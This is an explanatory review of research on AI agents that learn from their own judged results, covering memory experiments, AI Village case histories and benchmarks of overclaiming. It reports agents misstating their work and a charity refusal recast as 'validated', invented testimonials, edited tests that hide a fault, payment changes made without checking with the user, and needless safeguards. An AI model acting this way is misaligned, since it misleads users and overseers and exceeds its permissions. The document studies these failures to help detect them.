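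After a single failure, Grok 4.7 wrote the lesson "Historical success rate is a weak tie-break, not a health check", and then chose a tool that had succeeded in 119 of 180 runs over one that had succeeded in 155. In another task, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that "One failure is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)" and kept using the better tool. Grok and Kimi K3 were swayed by their own lessons but almost always ignored a note that simply ordered them to use the worse tool, so testing an agent with planted orders would have missed this problem.

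Lucky successes had almost no effect. After the worse tool happened to succeed, models given the lesson chose it 0.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% for models given the irrelevant note. This case matters most for self-credit, because the agent would be learning from a success it didn't cause. But the models had a long log showing that the other tool was better, which an agent with ten job seekers wouldn't have. The instructions may also have contributed, because for failures the writer was told to work out why the run failed, which assumes that something was wrong with it. The scripted runs also differed, because the agent gave a reason for choosing the better tool but none for choosing the worse one.

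The experiment is good evidence that a lesson can outweigh hundreds of recorded results that the model can see. Nakayashiki published the plan and the analysis code before running it, and the models were current. It doesn't show how often this happens in real work, since each model read one note about an invented task and only named the tool it would use. No note repeated the failure without giving advice, so part of the effect may come from mentioning the failure twice. Agents that help people often have no reliable log to check a lesson against, so they might rely on their lessons more, but the experiment didn't test a model without the log.

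### Lessons that outgrow their origins

In one of the backup tasks, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote a fairly sensible lesson, which was to try the other tool in the same run if the first one fails. In the next session, the model used this lesson as a reason to start a new run with the worse tool, even though the lesson applied only after the first tool had failed in that run.

In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of error by having five Claude models carry out minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the model asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the model finished the job and wrote a note for future sessions. A judge model rated the scope of each instruction and each note on a five-level scale, from permission for one action on one occasion to general permission for irreversible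 actions that affect other people. It rated 93% of the 599 notes as broader than the instruction, by an average of about two levels. One note about the user read "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions".

The researchers then gave the models simulated tasks with much higher stakes, such as changing payment details, where something in the records was a reason to check with the user first. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went ahead without asking in about 80% of cases when it had its note and in less than 1% without one. Claude Fable 5 went ahead in about 5% of cases with a note and about 1% without. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out this failure, so the rates don't predict how often it happens in ordinary use.

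In its notes about confirmation, the agent turned permission to skip confirmation for one chore into a general rule. This is an error of scope rather than of causal credit, because the agent didn't conclude that skipping confirmation had made anything better.

An agent can also correctly identify what solved a problem but apply the lesson too broadly. In another experiment, Liang and colleagues had models fix a software project in which the code was correct but a test was out of date, so updating the test correctly solved the problem. The models then worked on projects where the test was correct and the code had a fault, such as giving an unknown user an administrator's rights. With notes from a single repair session, Claude Sonnet 5 responded in 54% of cases by changing the test so that it no longer caught the fault, compared with 3% without notes.

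The lesson about naming a contact person could contain both errors. Suppose the ten people were all warehouse workers, and naming a contact made no difference to them. The agent is wrong about the cause, and its phrase "gets more people hired" also extends the claim to everyone. It then sends the same kind of message to ten nurses, six of whom find work, as they would have without it. The agent has now seen six successes out of ten twice, which looks like a replication, but the message did nothing either time. If the lesson had mentioned warehouse workers, the agent would have had some reason to ask whether nurses find work at a different rate without the message.

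*When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) measured the harm from broad lessons by comparing an agent's results with and without them in its memory. Many lessons improved results on tasks similar to the original but worsened them on tasks where the lessons only just applied. Broad, vague lessons did more harm than specific ones, and errors built up as the agent added more lessons.

An agent could store each lesson with the evidence for it. *Belief Memory* (2026) criticizes existing systems for storing lessons as flat statements that omit how uncertain the observations were. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) recommends keeping failed runs with their source evidence, so that an agent can check the basis of a lesson before reusing it. The job-search agent might write, "Six of ten warehouse workers found work after a message naming a contact. About four would have anyway. This hasn't been tested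 on anyone else." The agent would still have to respect those limits when it read the note. In one comparison by Liang and colleagues, models with narrower notes acted without the required check 79% of the time, not much less than the 86% for those with the broadest notes.

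## What agents in use say they achieved

When an agent finishes a job, it usually reports to the person who asked for it. Some of its claims are about the work it did, such as "I emailed 50 charities", and others are about effects on people, such as "the tool is helping families get benefits". The agent's transcript shows whether it sent the emails, but seldom whether the tool helped any family. Agents overclaim about both, meaning they report work or results that their transcripts don't show.

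Researchers have examined thousands of coding sessions and counted agents' false claims about the work they did. The evidence on agents' claims about what their work achieved is mostly case histories. Some of the best documented come from the AI Village, a public project of AI Digest that gives agents from several companies their own computers, internet access and a shared group chat, and sets them open-ended goals.

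### How a refusal became an endorsement

AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025) describes, day by day, the two weeks after the Village's agents received that goal on October 20, 2025. The agents decided to build a benefits screener, a website that shows people which government benefits they may qualify for. They spent most of the first week on broken links and failed attempts to put it online. In the second week, Claude Opus 4.1 published a separate version covering six countries. Reddit blocked the agents from promoting it there, so they turned to email on October 28 and had contacted more than 50 organizations by the end of the day.

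Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that only the charity Heifer International sent a real answer. Two of its representatives wrote back, one to Opus 4.1 and one to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and both declined. The reply to Sonnet 4.5 said only that Heifer couldn't accept the request and that its selection procedure was complex. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that Heifer had "politely declined but engaged with our outreach" and must therefore have reviewed the tool. It then told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but also "validated" it, and that this was "social proof".

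The agents made the claim stronger as they reused it. Sonnet 4.5 wrote to other charities that Heifer found the tool "valuable" and had tested how fast it loaded, although another agent, o3, had done that test. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the tool. Opus 4.1, which had received a refusal of its own, came to describe the tool as "Heifer International validated and deploying globally".

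Tekofsky estimates that the Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks, including those for a later campaign for a puzzle game. Most of the emails contained false statements. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. In the game campaign, the agents had no ambiguous reply to misread, but Opus 4.1 still wrote that many teachers were already using the game in class, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 made up testimonials. Most of the agents were accurate at first and started inventing things after five to ten emails. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote only seven emails, all truthful.

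Even if Heifer had adopted the screener, it would not have affected poverty unless people used it and received benefits they would otherwise have missed. According to AI Digest's summary, nobody used it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that summary, which carries a warning that it may contain inaccuracies. The summary mentions one refusal instead of two and says that Heifer "had at least reviewed the screener", the same unsupported inference that the agent Sonnet 4.5 had made from the refusal.

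The agents' note-taking may have helped the claim grow. AI Digest's *How the AI Village works* explains that each agent writes down what it wants to remember before starting a new session, and has to shorten its notes when they get too long. An agent shortening a note like "declined, but reviewed our tool" could easily drop the word "declined". But this can't fully explain what Opus 4.1 did, because its notes contained both the refusal and the claim of social proof when Tekofsky checked them.

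### Breakthroughs in therapy

Three weeks before the poverty goal, AI Digest asked the agents to help each other overcome their recurring problems. AI Digest's *Give each other therapy* reports that Grok 4 said its problem was repeating the same action when a computer screen didn't respond. Later that day, it pressed the Enter key more than 20 times without result. Opus 4.1 told it to click the "Go" button instead, adding that "recognizing it and pivoting NOW is the therapy breakthrough!" Grok 4 stopped and replied that it was applying the advice, but over the following days it again repeated actions that weren't working, dozens more times.

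Opus's message probably ended that loop, since it named the button to click and Grok said it would follow the suggestion. But calling this a "breakthrough" implied that Grok's habits had changed, which nobody could have known within minutes. The agents also tended to step in when a loop was at its worst, and some improvement was likely then anyway because of regression to the mean.

The summary of the week still credits the therapy with "measurable behavioral improvements" but doesn't compare how often agents got stuck before and after it. Its main example is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had posted the same message 11 times in 17 minutes and later stayed silent for 175 minutes. Gemini clearly posted less, but that doesn't show that it got anything done. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote this summary, and an agent running on the same model had joined the Village during the therapy week.

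The Village followed up more carefully on a similar episode in 2026. Gemini 2.5 Pro was convinced that an adversary was operating through its computer, and the other agents talked it out of this in nine minutes. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* reports that the correction was still in Gemini's memory a week later. Gemini had also started accepting its assigned goals again, but it was no better at achieving them, because it now blamed software bugs for its own misclicks. After nine minutes, an agent could have correctly claimed that Gemini's belief had changed, but it would have been wrong to expect Gemini's work to improve as a result.

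### Outcomes that depended on people

In September 2025, the agents' goal was to design, run and write up an experiment on how an AI's personality affects whether people trust it. According to AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment*, they planned 18 experimental conditions and calculated that they needed 126 participants, but they got 39. When Opus 4.1 exported the answers, it found that nobody had been assigned to a condition. The survey had asked for the last digit of each person's birth year, which was supposed to determine their condition, but the agents had never built the step that used it. With no conditions to compare, the agents could not tell from the answers whether personality affected trust.

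On this occasion the agents reported their failure accurately. One recorded a "final, unrecoverable data collection error, which prevents any further analysis", and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a final report criticizing the experiment. Staff had prevented a more serious problem earlier. Tekofsky explains in *Research Robots* that they stepped in because the agents were about to promise participants payment, confidentiality and ethics approval that they couldn't provide.

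The Village's two charity drives illustrate how much an outcome can depend on things other than the agents' ability. In spring 2025, four agents raised $1,984, according to AI Digest's timeline. In 2026, newer and more capable agents worked for a similar number of hours and raised $510, about a quarter as much.

AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) gives a different explanation. In 2025, the main source of donations was people who followed the agents, and they could also join the group chat and help. By 2026, the chat was closed to people and an AI fundraiser was no longer a novelty. The agents also chose poorly by aiming most of their promotion at other AIs. Nobody measured how much each of these factors reduced donations. We also don't know how much the donors would have given to charity without either drive, so even the $1,984 isn't an estimate of the agents' effect.

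An effort to clean up parks in early 2026 depended on volunteers in the same way. AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!* reports 13 signups and one documented cleanup, by someone who cleaned a park in Philadelphia on their own initiative before any of the planned events. Another volunteer wrote that the agents' article on why parks stay dirty "got my attention", which is some evidence that the agents contributed. The model-written summary criticizes the agents for "phantom accomplishments", such as fixes they thought they had made but hadn't. It also credits them with "successfully recruiting real humans to clean a park", but the account ends the day before the main cleanup was due.

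Some newer agents have made more modest claims. During the 2026 charity drive, Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot) announced on a public forum that the agents had raised "a confirmed $115 from 3 supporters" and linked to a tracking page where readers could check both numbers. It still credited the agents with the money ("we've now raised"), but it didn't claim that the campaign had saved lives or persuaded people who would not otherwise have given.

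In mid-2026 the Village set a goal much like the poverty one, to reduce global suffering. AI Digest reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had a free "Help Kit" online within eleven minutes, and that in five days the team published fourteen pages on topics such as extreme heat. The kit went online much faster than the benefits screener, which took more than a week, but that isn't evidence that the kit reduced suffering.

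The following month, 22 agents each received a different goal. According to AI Digest, Opus 4.8's goal was to maximize the success of all the others. It built them a shared hub and relayed messages between them. To report honestly on that goal, Opus 4.8 would have to estimate how the other 21 agents would have done without its help, but there was no comparison group pursuing the same goals without it.

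### Frequency, intent and cause

Episodes like these show that agents can report a refusal as an endorsement, but not how often they do. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* calls them "existence proofs". The Village runs only one copy of each model, with one continuous memory, so an odd note from an early session can affect everything that copy does afterwards. People are also more likely to write about a false claim that a charity endorsed something than about seven accurate emails.

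We also can't tell from these episodes whether an agent meant to deceive. Tekofsky found no stated intention to lie in the Claude agents' reasoning about Heifer. A wider review of 109,000 summaries of agents' reasoning found 64 cases where an agent expressed an intention to make something up and then did so. These figures don't give the rate of deliberate deception, because many of the summaries probably had nothing to do with reporting, and an agent could intend to deceive without writing it down.

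Finding the cause of a false claim is just as hard. The Heifer claim could have grown because of Sonnet 4.5's first misreading, the agents' trust in one another, their training or the pressure to get a reply. To separate these causes, someone would have to rerun the episode many times, changing one factor at a time. Comparisons between older and newer agents have the same problem. Tekofsky judged that agents from late 2025 tended to be more truthful than those from early in the year, but the goals had also changed, and staff eventually told the agents to stop sending unsolicited messages, which removed one of the main occasions for exaggeration.

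### Counting false claims about work

Claims about work done are easier to count because researchers can compare them with the transcript. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduced OverclaimBench, a test in which agents must review every file in a collection. The five tasks include checking a billing service for security flaws and vetting a set of mathematical proofs. Each task's files were small enough in total for the model to read them all. The researchers counted a file as touched if the agent saw even one line that appeared only in that file.

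Twelve models did 1,140 reviews, and in 67.9% of them the agent left at least one file untouched. Of the reports on these incomplete reviews, 52.8% falsely claimed that the agent had read everything, 27.5% didn't mention the gap, and 19.6% admitted it. Smyth and colleagues call the first two kinds misleading, which gives a total of 80.4% after rounding. That share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna, both fairly recent models.

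Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects that researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 77%, but their readers knew it had gaps.

The figures are lower for ordinary coding work. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied about 8,600 real sessions for the research organization Transluce. Some came from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' conversations with coding agents, and the rest from Transluce's own work. Zhang used a model to find overselling, meaning messages that would lead a reasonable user to think the work was more complete or better checked than it was. The model found overselling in 34.7% of the SWE-chat sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%. In Transluce's own sessions, the figures were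 5.7% and 0.1%. Transluce's headline figure of "around 2%" therefore describes severe overselling in the public sessions, while the rate across both sets was about 1%.

Overselling counted as severe only if it was blatant or had serious consequences. In one severe case, an agent's tool for asking the user questions was broken and returned sixteen blank answers. The agent wrote a specific decision for each and saved them as the user's choices. In a milder case, an agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working" although it couldn't see the page. It had written the code for the link and put it online, so it had some reason to think the link was there.

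Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from SWE-chat by hand and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.2% of them. They also studied claims that the agent admitted were wrong after a user challenged them. In 69% of those they could classify, the agent had overstated its success. One agent reported that its repair "ensures tables exist" in a database, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent had changed the code, but the new code skipped every instruction it was supposed to run. Users sent an average of 4.3 further messages to deal with a problem like this.

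### Why the rates differ

The table shows these figures next to one from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, in which Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for developers' complaints and corrections in 20,574 sessions.

| Study | What the figure is a share of | What it counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Incomplete file reviews | Reports that misled about coverage | 80.4% |
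| Smyth and colleagues | All file reviews | Reports that misled about coverage | 54.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | Single reports in SWE-chat | At least one false or unsupported claim | 37.2% |
| Transluce | Whole sessions in SWE-chat | Any overselling | 34.7% |
| Tang and colleagues | Problems that developers objected to | Inaccurate reports by the agent | 22.6% |
| Transluce | Whole sessions in SWE-chat | Severe overselling | 1.8% |

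Much of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. Smyth and colleagues used large collections of files and scattered the evidence across them, because simpler collections didn't reliably produce overclaiming. They warn against applying their rates to agents' work in general. Developers in SWE-chat asked for whatever they needed, including quick jobs that an agent could easily finish and report accurately.

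The measured rate depends as much on the threshold for counting a case as on the task. In the same SWE-chat sessions, Transluce's rate is 34.7% if every case counts and 1.8% if only severe ones do. Smyth and colleagues counted failing to mention unread files as misleading, and without those reports their rate would fall from 80.4% to 52.8%. Transluce also judged each session by its worst moment, so a claim that the agent later corrected still counted. A long session gives an agent more chances to oversell than a single report because it contains more messages, so the similarity between the 34.7% and 37.2% rates is partly a coincidence.

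Tang and colleagues' 22.6% is a share of complaints, so it doesn't measure how often agents misreport. It also leaves out false reports that no developer noticed. The share grew over time while complaints overall became less frequent. This could happen without agents misreporting more often, if their other mistakes declined faster.

Some of the variation may come from the judges. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) used a model to help decide whether the log of an agent's actions supported each claim in its final report, and classed 35.3% of claims as unsupported. When 99 of the model's decisions were checked by hand, the human coder accepted only 36% of the claims, while the model had accepted 67%. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.185. The researchers therefore concluded only that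 the true share of unsupported claims was probably higher than 35.3%, because the model had been lenient.

Their other measures held up better, and they indicate how little a final report contains. The typical session involved 59 actions, and the typical report made four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. Nobody wants a report that lists every file the agent opened, so these omissions aren't dishonest in themselves, but they mean that readers can rarely tell from the report whether a claim is true. One agent wrote "All tests pass" after searching through the test files but never running them. When agents departed from their original plans, their reports also tended to resemble the plan more than what they had done.

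### Which reports to believe

Smyth and colleagues suggest that agents overclaim because training rewards work that looks successful, and a report may look worse if it mentions a gap. They didn't test this. They note that OpenAI blamed a similar process for o3's false claims about its own actions, and responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, and they still misled in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. The training may still have helped, but nobody has published results for the same models without it.

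When Smyth and colleagues required six models to hand parts of the review to other agents, the models were more likely to touch every file. But 83% to 100% of their reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading, depending on the model.

Automatic checking looks more promising for claims about work. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the transcript. It scored 93% on a scale where 100% is perfect, about 13 points more than the same model scored when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. Such a detector could have caught the claim that Heifer had adopted the screener, because the refusals were in the agents' inboxes. It couldn't have determined whether the screener helped anyone, because no transcript contained that information.

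Readers without a detector can at least consider whether an agent claims success or admits falling short. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents built other agents and reported on the results. The records contradicted nine reports that claimed the work was complete, but none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. With only 21 such reports, their true error rate could still be as high as about 13%.

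## How self-judged success keeps a bad strategy in place

An agent that overstates its success in a lesson it saves can mislead itself. It acts, judges the result, and stores the strategy if the result looked good. It then retrieves that strategy for the next similar job and repeats the process. It keeps collecting results for the strategy it kept but gets none for the ones it dropped. If its original judgment was wrong, the loop may never correct it.

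Suppose a customer-service agent can handle billing problems in two ways. It can explain the most likely cause and close the case, which solves the problem for 40% of customers. Or it can try to correct the account, check whether the correction worked and pass the case to a person if it didn't. This solves 60% of problems without a person's help. The agent counts a case as resolved unless the customer writes back or a person takes over, so its count includes assumed resolutions, which are cases counted only because the customer went silent.

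With either method, 95% of the customers whose problem the agent solved don't write back. Half of the customers who got a wrong explanation also give up and don't write back. When a correction fails, the agent nearly always notices and passes the case on, so only 5% of those failures count as resolved.

| Of 100 customers | Explain and close | Correct or pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Problems the agent solves | 40 | 60 |
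| Solved problems that count as resolved | 38 | 57 |
| Unsolved problems that count as resolved | 30 | 2 |
| Score the agent records | 68% | 59% |

The agent stores "Explain the likely cause and close the case" as its best method, although correcting accounts solves 50% more problems. Correcting accounts gets a lower score because the agent admits its failures when it uses that method.

A model grading the transcripts could give the same scores, because a wrong explanation looks much like a right one, while a failed correction produces an error message. Self-attribution bias could widen the gap if the agent treated its usual method as its own work and the alternative as someone else's. Even an accurate count of solved problems would overstate the agent's effect, because some customers would have sorted out their bills without it.

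### Why more runs don't help

The score that a judge gives a strategy is

score = p × a + (1 − p) × l

where p is the strategy's true success rate, a is the share of successes the judge accepts and l is the share of failures it accepts, or its leniency. For explaining, this gives 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.68.

A lenient judge reverses the order of two methods only if it is more lenient toward the worse one. If it accepted half the failures of both methods, explaining would score 68% and correcting accounts 77%. The gap would shrink from 20 points to 9, so the agent would need more cases to detect it but would eventually choose correctly. If the judge treats correcting accounts as it does in the example, explaining comes out ahead whenever the judge accepts more than 35% of explaining's failures.

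More cases reduce errors due to chance but not the error in how the agent judges its own success, so the agent becomes more certain of the wrong answer as it gains experience. After 20 cases with each method, the better one still has roughly a one in five chance of scoring higher through luck, but after 1,000 cases with each, it has almost no chance.

### Picking winners and dropping losers

An agent that picks the highest-scoring of several strategies will usually overestimate it, because the top-scoring strategy tends to have been lucky. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it is why the best of the ten useless job-search strategies looked good. Systems that rewrite the software around an agent can make the same mistake. Nakayashiki cites work on robot agents in which a revision could be adopted after a lucky run.

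An agent that chooses a method because it got lucky will discover the mistake if it keeps counting results, but more counting won't correct for a judge that is consistently more lenient toward some methods. Suppose five methods each solve 40% of problems. The judge accepts 95% of every method's correct solutions, but it also accepts 10% of the first method's failures, 20% of the second's, and so on up to 50% of the fifth's. The methods' scores will run from 44% to 68%. The agent will pick the fifth method, whose failures are hardest to notice, and that method will keep scoring 68%.

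The agent could also settle on a worse method because it explores too little, rarely trying anything except what currently looks best. Suppose it judges every case correctly, tries each method once and then always uses the one with the better average. There is a 16% chance (0.4 × 0.4) that explaining works the first time and correcting the account doesn't. The agent will then never correct an account again, because the average for correcting stays at zero and the average for explaining always stays above zero after that first success. If the agent counts assumed resolutions as successes, the chance of getting stuck this way rises to 28% (0.68 × 0.41).

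An agent that overrates a method keeps using it and discovers its mistake if it judges the results correctly, but one that underrates a method stops using it and gets no more evidence about it.

The evidence on whether language models explore enough is mixed and comes from short games. The models in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits* tended to stay with whichever option won early, while GPT-5 experimented successfully with the imaginary machine, where its only task was discovery. An agent with customers waiting is more like the people in the drug experiments who were trying to cure patients, because it has little reason to withhold a method it believes works.

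### How ReasoningBank labels its own runs

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory system that runs this loop without access to the right answers. Before each task, the agent searches its memory for similar past tasks and adds their lessons to its instructions. Afterwards, a judge model reads the request and the record of the run and labels the run a success or a failure. A model then writes lessons about what to repeat if the label is success, or what to avoid if it is failure. The system adds these lessons to the memory without removing anything.

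This memory raised three models' success rates by 4.6 to 8.3 percentage points on 684 web-browsing tasks from the WebArena benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained the most, going from 40.5% to 48.8%. On real software repairs, the memory raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate from 54.0% to 57.4%. Self-labeled memory can help, at least with models of that generation.

The judge correctly assessed 72.7% of the runs on WebArena's shopping tasks. To test how much its mistakes mattered, Ouyang and colleagues replaced it with simulated judges that randomly flipped some of the true labels. Success rates were similar for judges that were right 70% to 90% of the time, and highest with true labels. They concluded that the system is robust to labeling errors.

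Random errors in judging success are the least harmful kind here, because they affect every strategy equally. A judge that was right 70% of the time about both billing methods would score them 46% and 54%, which is the right order. The judge in the example picks the worse method even though it is more accurate overall. It is right about 68% of the cases that end with an explanation and 95% of the others, or about 82% of all cases if the agent uses both methods equally.

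### Copying past answers

The effect of a wrong label depends on how closely the agent follows what it retrieves. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents built on GPT-4o mini. One answered questions about hospital records by writing code, one predicted the path a car should take, and one identified attacks on computer networks. Each agent retrieved the most similar past cases before it answered. When a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agent's output tended to resemble the stored output, a tendency the researchers call experience-following.

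They then varied what the agents could add to a small starting memory. The table gives the resulting success rates.

| What the agent stored | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Runs that a model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Runs that passed a check against the right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

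Storing only the runs that a model approved nearly doubled the hospital agent's accuracy, but it left the driving agent worse off than storing nothing. To test whether copied mistakes were responsible, Xiong and colleagues reran the driving test with the same retrieved cases but replaced the agent's own outputs with correct ones. The gap between the two versions grew over time when the agent had stored every run or every run that a model approved, and it closed when the agent had stored only runs that passed the strict check.

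Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, measured how leniently models grade themselves. On factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 31% of its own wrong answers, GPT-5.4 accepted 41% and GPT-5.4-mini 54%. The researchers then had an agent answer 1,534 questions by writing database queries. For each question, the agent saw its four most similar earlier attempts and the grades it had given them. It passed 90% of its correct queries and 76% of its wrong ones, and 42% of the queries it passed were wrong.

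Asadolahi and colleagues argue that the loop itself produced many of these errors. The agent made more mistakes when more of the approved examples in front of it were wrong, and this remained true among questions of similar difficulty. They describe the relationship as

error rate = 0.32 + 0.38 × (share of approved examples that are wrong)

and calculate that without this feedback only 28% of the approved queries would have been wrong. That figure assumes that an agent with a spotless memory would get 32% of the questions wrong. The agent actually got 47.6% wrong when it had no memory at all. A grader that passes 76% of wrong queries and 90% of correct ones would have approved a set of queries of which

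(0.476 × 0.76) / (0.476 × 0.76 + 0.524 × 0.90) = 43%

were wrong, about as many as in the real memory. The experiment is therefore good evidence that self-grading fills a memory with approved mistakes, but weaker evidence that reusing them multiplied the mistakes. The self-graded memory even helped slightly, raising accuracy from 52.4% to 54.0%. Its errors used up most of the benefit that a cleaner memory could have provided.

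### Notes that gain ground

A bad strategy can take hold even when the agent learns the true result of every task. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) retested ReasoningBank and an earlier memory system on web-browsing tasks with GPT-5-mini, and told the model that wrote the notes whether each task had succeeded. Some tasks asked for the distance between two places. When the map website didn't load, the agent used the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a globe. The result occasionally matched the expected answer, so the agent saved the formula as a useful approach. The earlier this note appeared in a run, the more often the agent retrieved and reused it.

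The effect of memory also depended on the order of the tasks. ReasoningBank raised the success rate on WebArena by 1.5 percentage points in the benchmark's usual order, a gain that could be due to chance. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, it lowered the success rate by 4.5 points. The usual order begins with easy tasks, which may have given the agent better notes to build on. Adding details about how the tasks were scored, which actions had failed and what the browser could do recovered 31% of the loss.

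Repeated runs of the same setup also tended to differ more with memory than without it. The spread was larger in 17 of 24 comparisons, though three runs per setup give only a rough estimate of it. On one group of tasks, the gap between the best and worst runs was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 points with ReasoningBank. Chance events early in a run can affect which notes the agent writes, and those notes then affect later tasks.

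These results are much less favorable than the original ones, partly because the newer model performed better without memory. It solved 55.3% of the 684 tasks without any memory, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved 53.9% of them with ReasoningBank.

A useless strategy can even have a perfect record if it guards against something that never happens. In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave five models the records of a simple board game and asked them to choose safeguards for the agent that played it. One safeguard blocked a particular kind of illegal move. Every move in the records was legal, but in some games a player had returned to the same square. Models added the needless safeguard in 15 of 60 runs, 11 of which were by GLM-5.1. Some justified it on the grounds that returning to a square probably broke a rule. When the records showed no player returning to a square, no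 model added the safeguard.

Wang and colleagues then let the models revise their choices over four rounds, and the number of runs with the needless safeguard rose from 1 to 11 of 60. The models could not remove anything, so the number could not fall, and the result is weak evidence about systems that can delete. When the researchers asked models that had added the safeguard to reconsider, with no new information, the models often removed it. A score based on failures could not have exposed the mistake, because there were no failures with or without the safeguard. Requiring models to cite a real failure that a safeguard would have stopped kept the needless one out of all 60 runs, and the models still adopted the safeguards they needed.

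Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, studied an agent that keeps writing to a store that never loses records. The agent answered questions using retrieved records and saved each answer as a new record. Of 220 runs that began with 90% false records, nearly all ended with the store either largely cleaned up or overwhelmingly false. Only 3.6% ended in a middle range that would have held 20.6% of them if the outcomes had been evenly spread, so an average over the runs describes hardly any of them.

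Whether the store got better or worse depended mainly on how readily a model copied a falsehood as more of the retrieved records repeated it. Chen and colleagues used this tendency to correctly predict the outcome of 353 of 360 runs on real facts. When every retrieved record was false, models copied the falsehood 71% of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41% of the time for those they knew best. Knowledge from training can therefore help a store become more accurate, but newer and larger models could still end up with mostly false stores, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in all 20 of its runs. These rates apply to an agent that retrieves records at random. Ranking the records by similarity, as real systems usually do, changed the share of runs that ended badly by 50 percentage points.

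Bad advice does little damage if the agent ignores it. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tampered with the memories of agents in four systems. Performance generally fell when they scrambled or replaced full records of past runs, but usually changed little when they did the same to short written lessons. Removing ReasoningBank's lessons lowered success rates, but replacing them with irrelevant text or strings of symbols had little effect. Some of ReasoningBank's benefit may therefore depend little on the content of its lessons.

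This fits the experiments by Xiong and colleagues, whose agents copied full past cases rather than lessons. It is harder to reconcile with Nakayashiki's finding that a lesson from one chance failure could steer models away from the better of two tools. One difference is that those lessons were directly relevant to the choice the model faced. Replacing a lesson with a string of symbols also doesn't test what a plausible but mistaken lesson would do, because the symbols contain no bad advice to follow.

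### From the laboratory to agents in use

In these experiments, agents saved mistaken answers and tricks, retrieved them again and sometimes performed worse as a result. None of the experiments gave an agent two working strategies and tested whether its own ratings would lead it to drop the better one. The idea that this happens in practice is an inference from the separate steps, each of which has some evidence. Chen and colleagues say they did not measure how often it happens to the stores of deployed agents.

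In a documented case from the AI Village, outside a controlled test, Claude Opus 4.1 kept claiming a charity's endorsement even though it had recorded the charity's refusal in its own notes. This doesn't show that the false belief kept the agents from using a better strategy, because they had no accurate count of what their emails achieved.

Customer service is a likely place for the full loop to occur, because it is easy to count customers who go silent but often hard to count solved problems. A company that paid its vendor for each resolved case would pay for 68 cases per 100 under the worse billing method and 59 under the better one, so the vendor would have little reason to question the count. Showing that a real service had settled on a worse method this way would require finding out what happened to customers who went silent under at least two methods.

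### Breaking the loop

Using a stronger model as the judge helped little when Asadolahi and colleagues tried it on 300 of Claude Haiku 4.5's graded answers. Regrading by GPT-5.4 raised the correlation between the grades and the truth from 0.22 to 0.32. Averaging the grades of a panel of three models raised it only to 0.27, and the panel's mistakes overlapped with Haiku's. A checker that looked up outside evidence raised it to 0.81.

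Outside evidence can be simple. For the database agent, the researchers flagged queries that crashed, returned nothing when there should have been an answer, or searched for a name that wasn't in the question. These checks didn't use the correct answers, but about 90% of the flagged queries were wrong, and marking them as untrustworthy raised the agent's accuracy from 54.0% to 56.9%. In the billing example, the company could check the accounts of 100 randomly chosen customers for each method. It would expect to find a difference of 20 percentage points, with a standard error of about 7, and would learn more from this than from any number of cases assumed to be resolved.

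The consistency of an agent's answers is a poor substitute for such checks. When Chen and colleagues let agents store an answer only if it passed a consistency test, every model's store ended up about 99% false. Most of the records were false, so the consistent answers tended to be false too.

A developer can also try to prove a lesson wrong before the agent stores it. *When Should Agents Remember?* describes a system that rewrites each lesson as a testable claim that states when the lesson applies, what to do differently and what should improve. The system compares the agent's results with and without the lesson on 8 tasks where the lesson should help, 16 chosen to expose its limits and 16 that the agent could already solve. If a useful lesson fails only in certain situations, the system narrows it once and tests it again.

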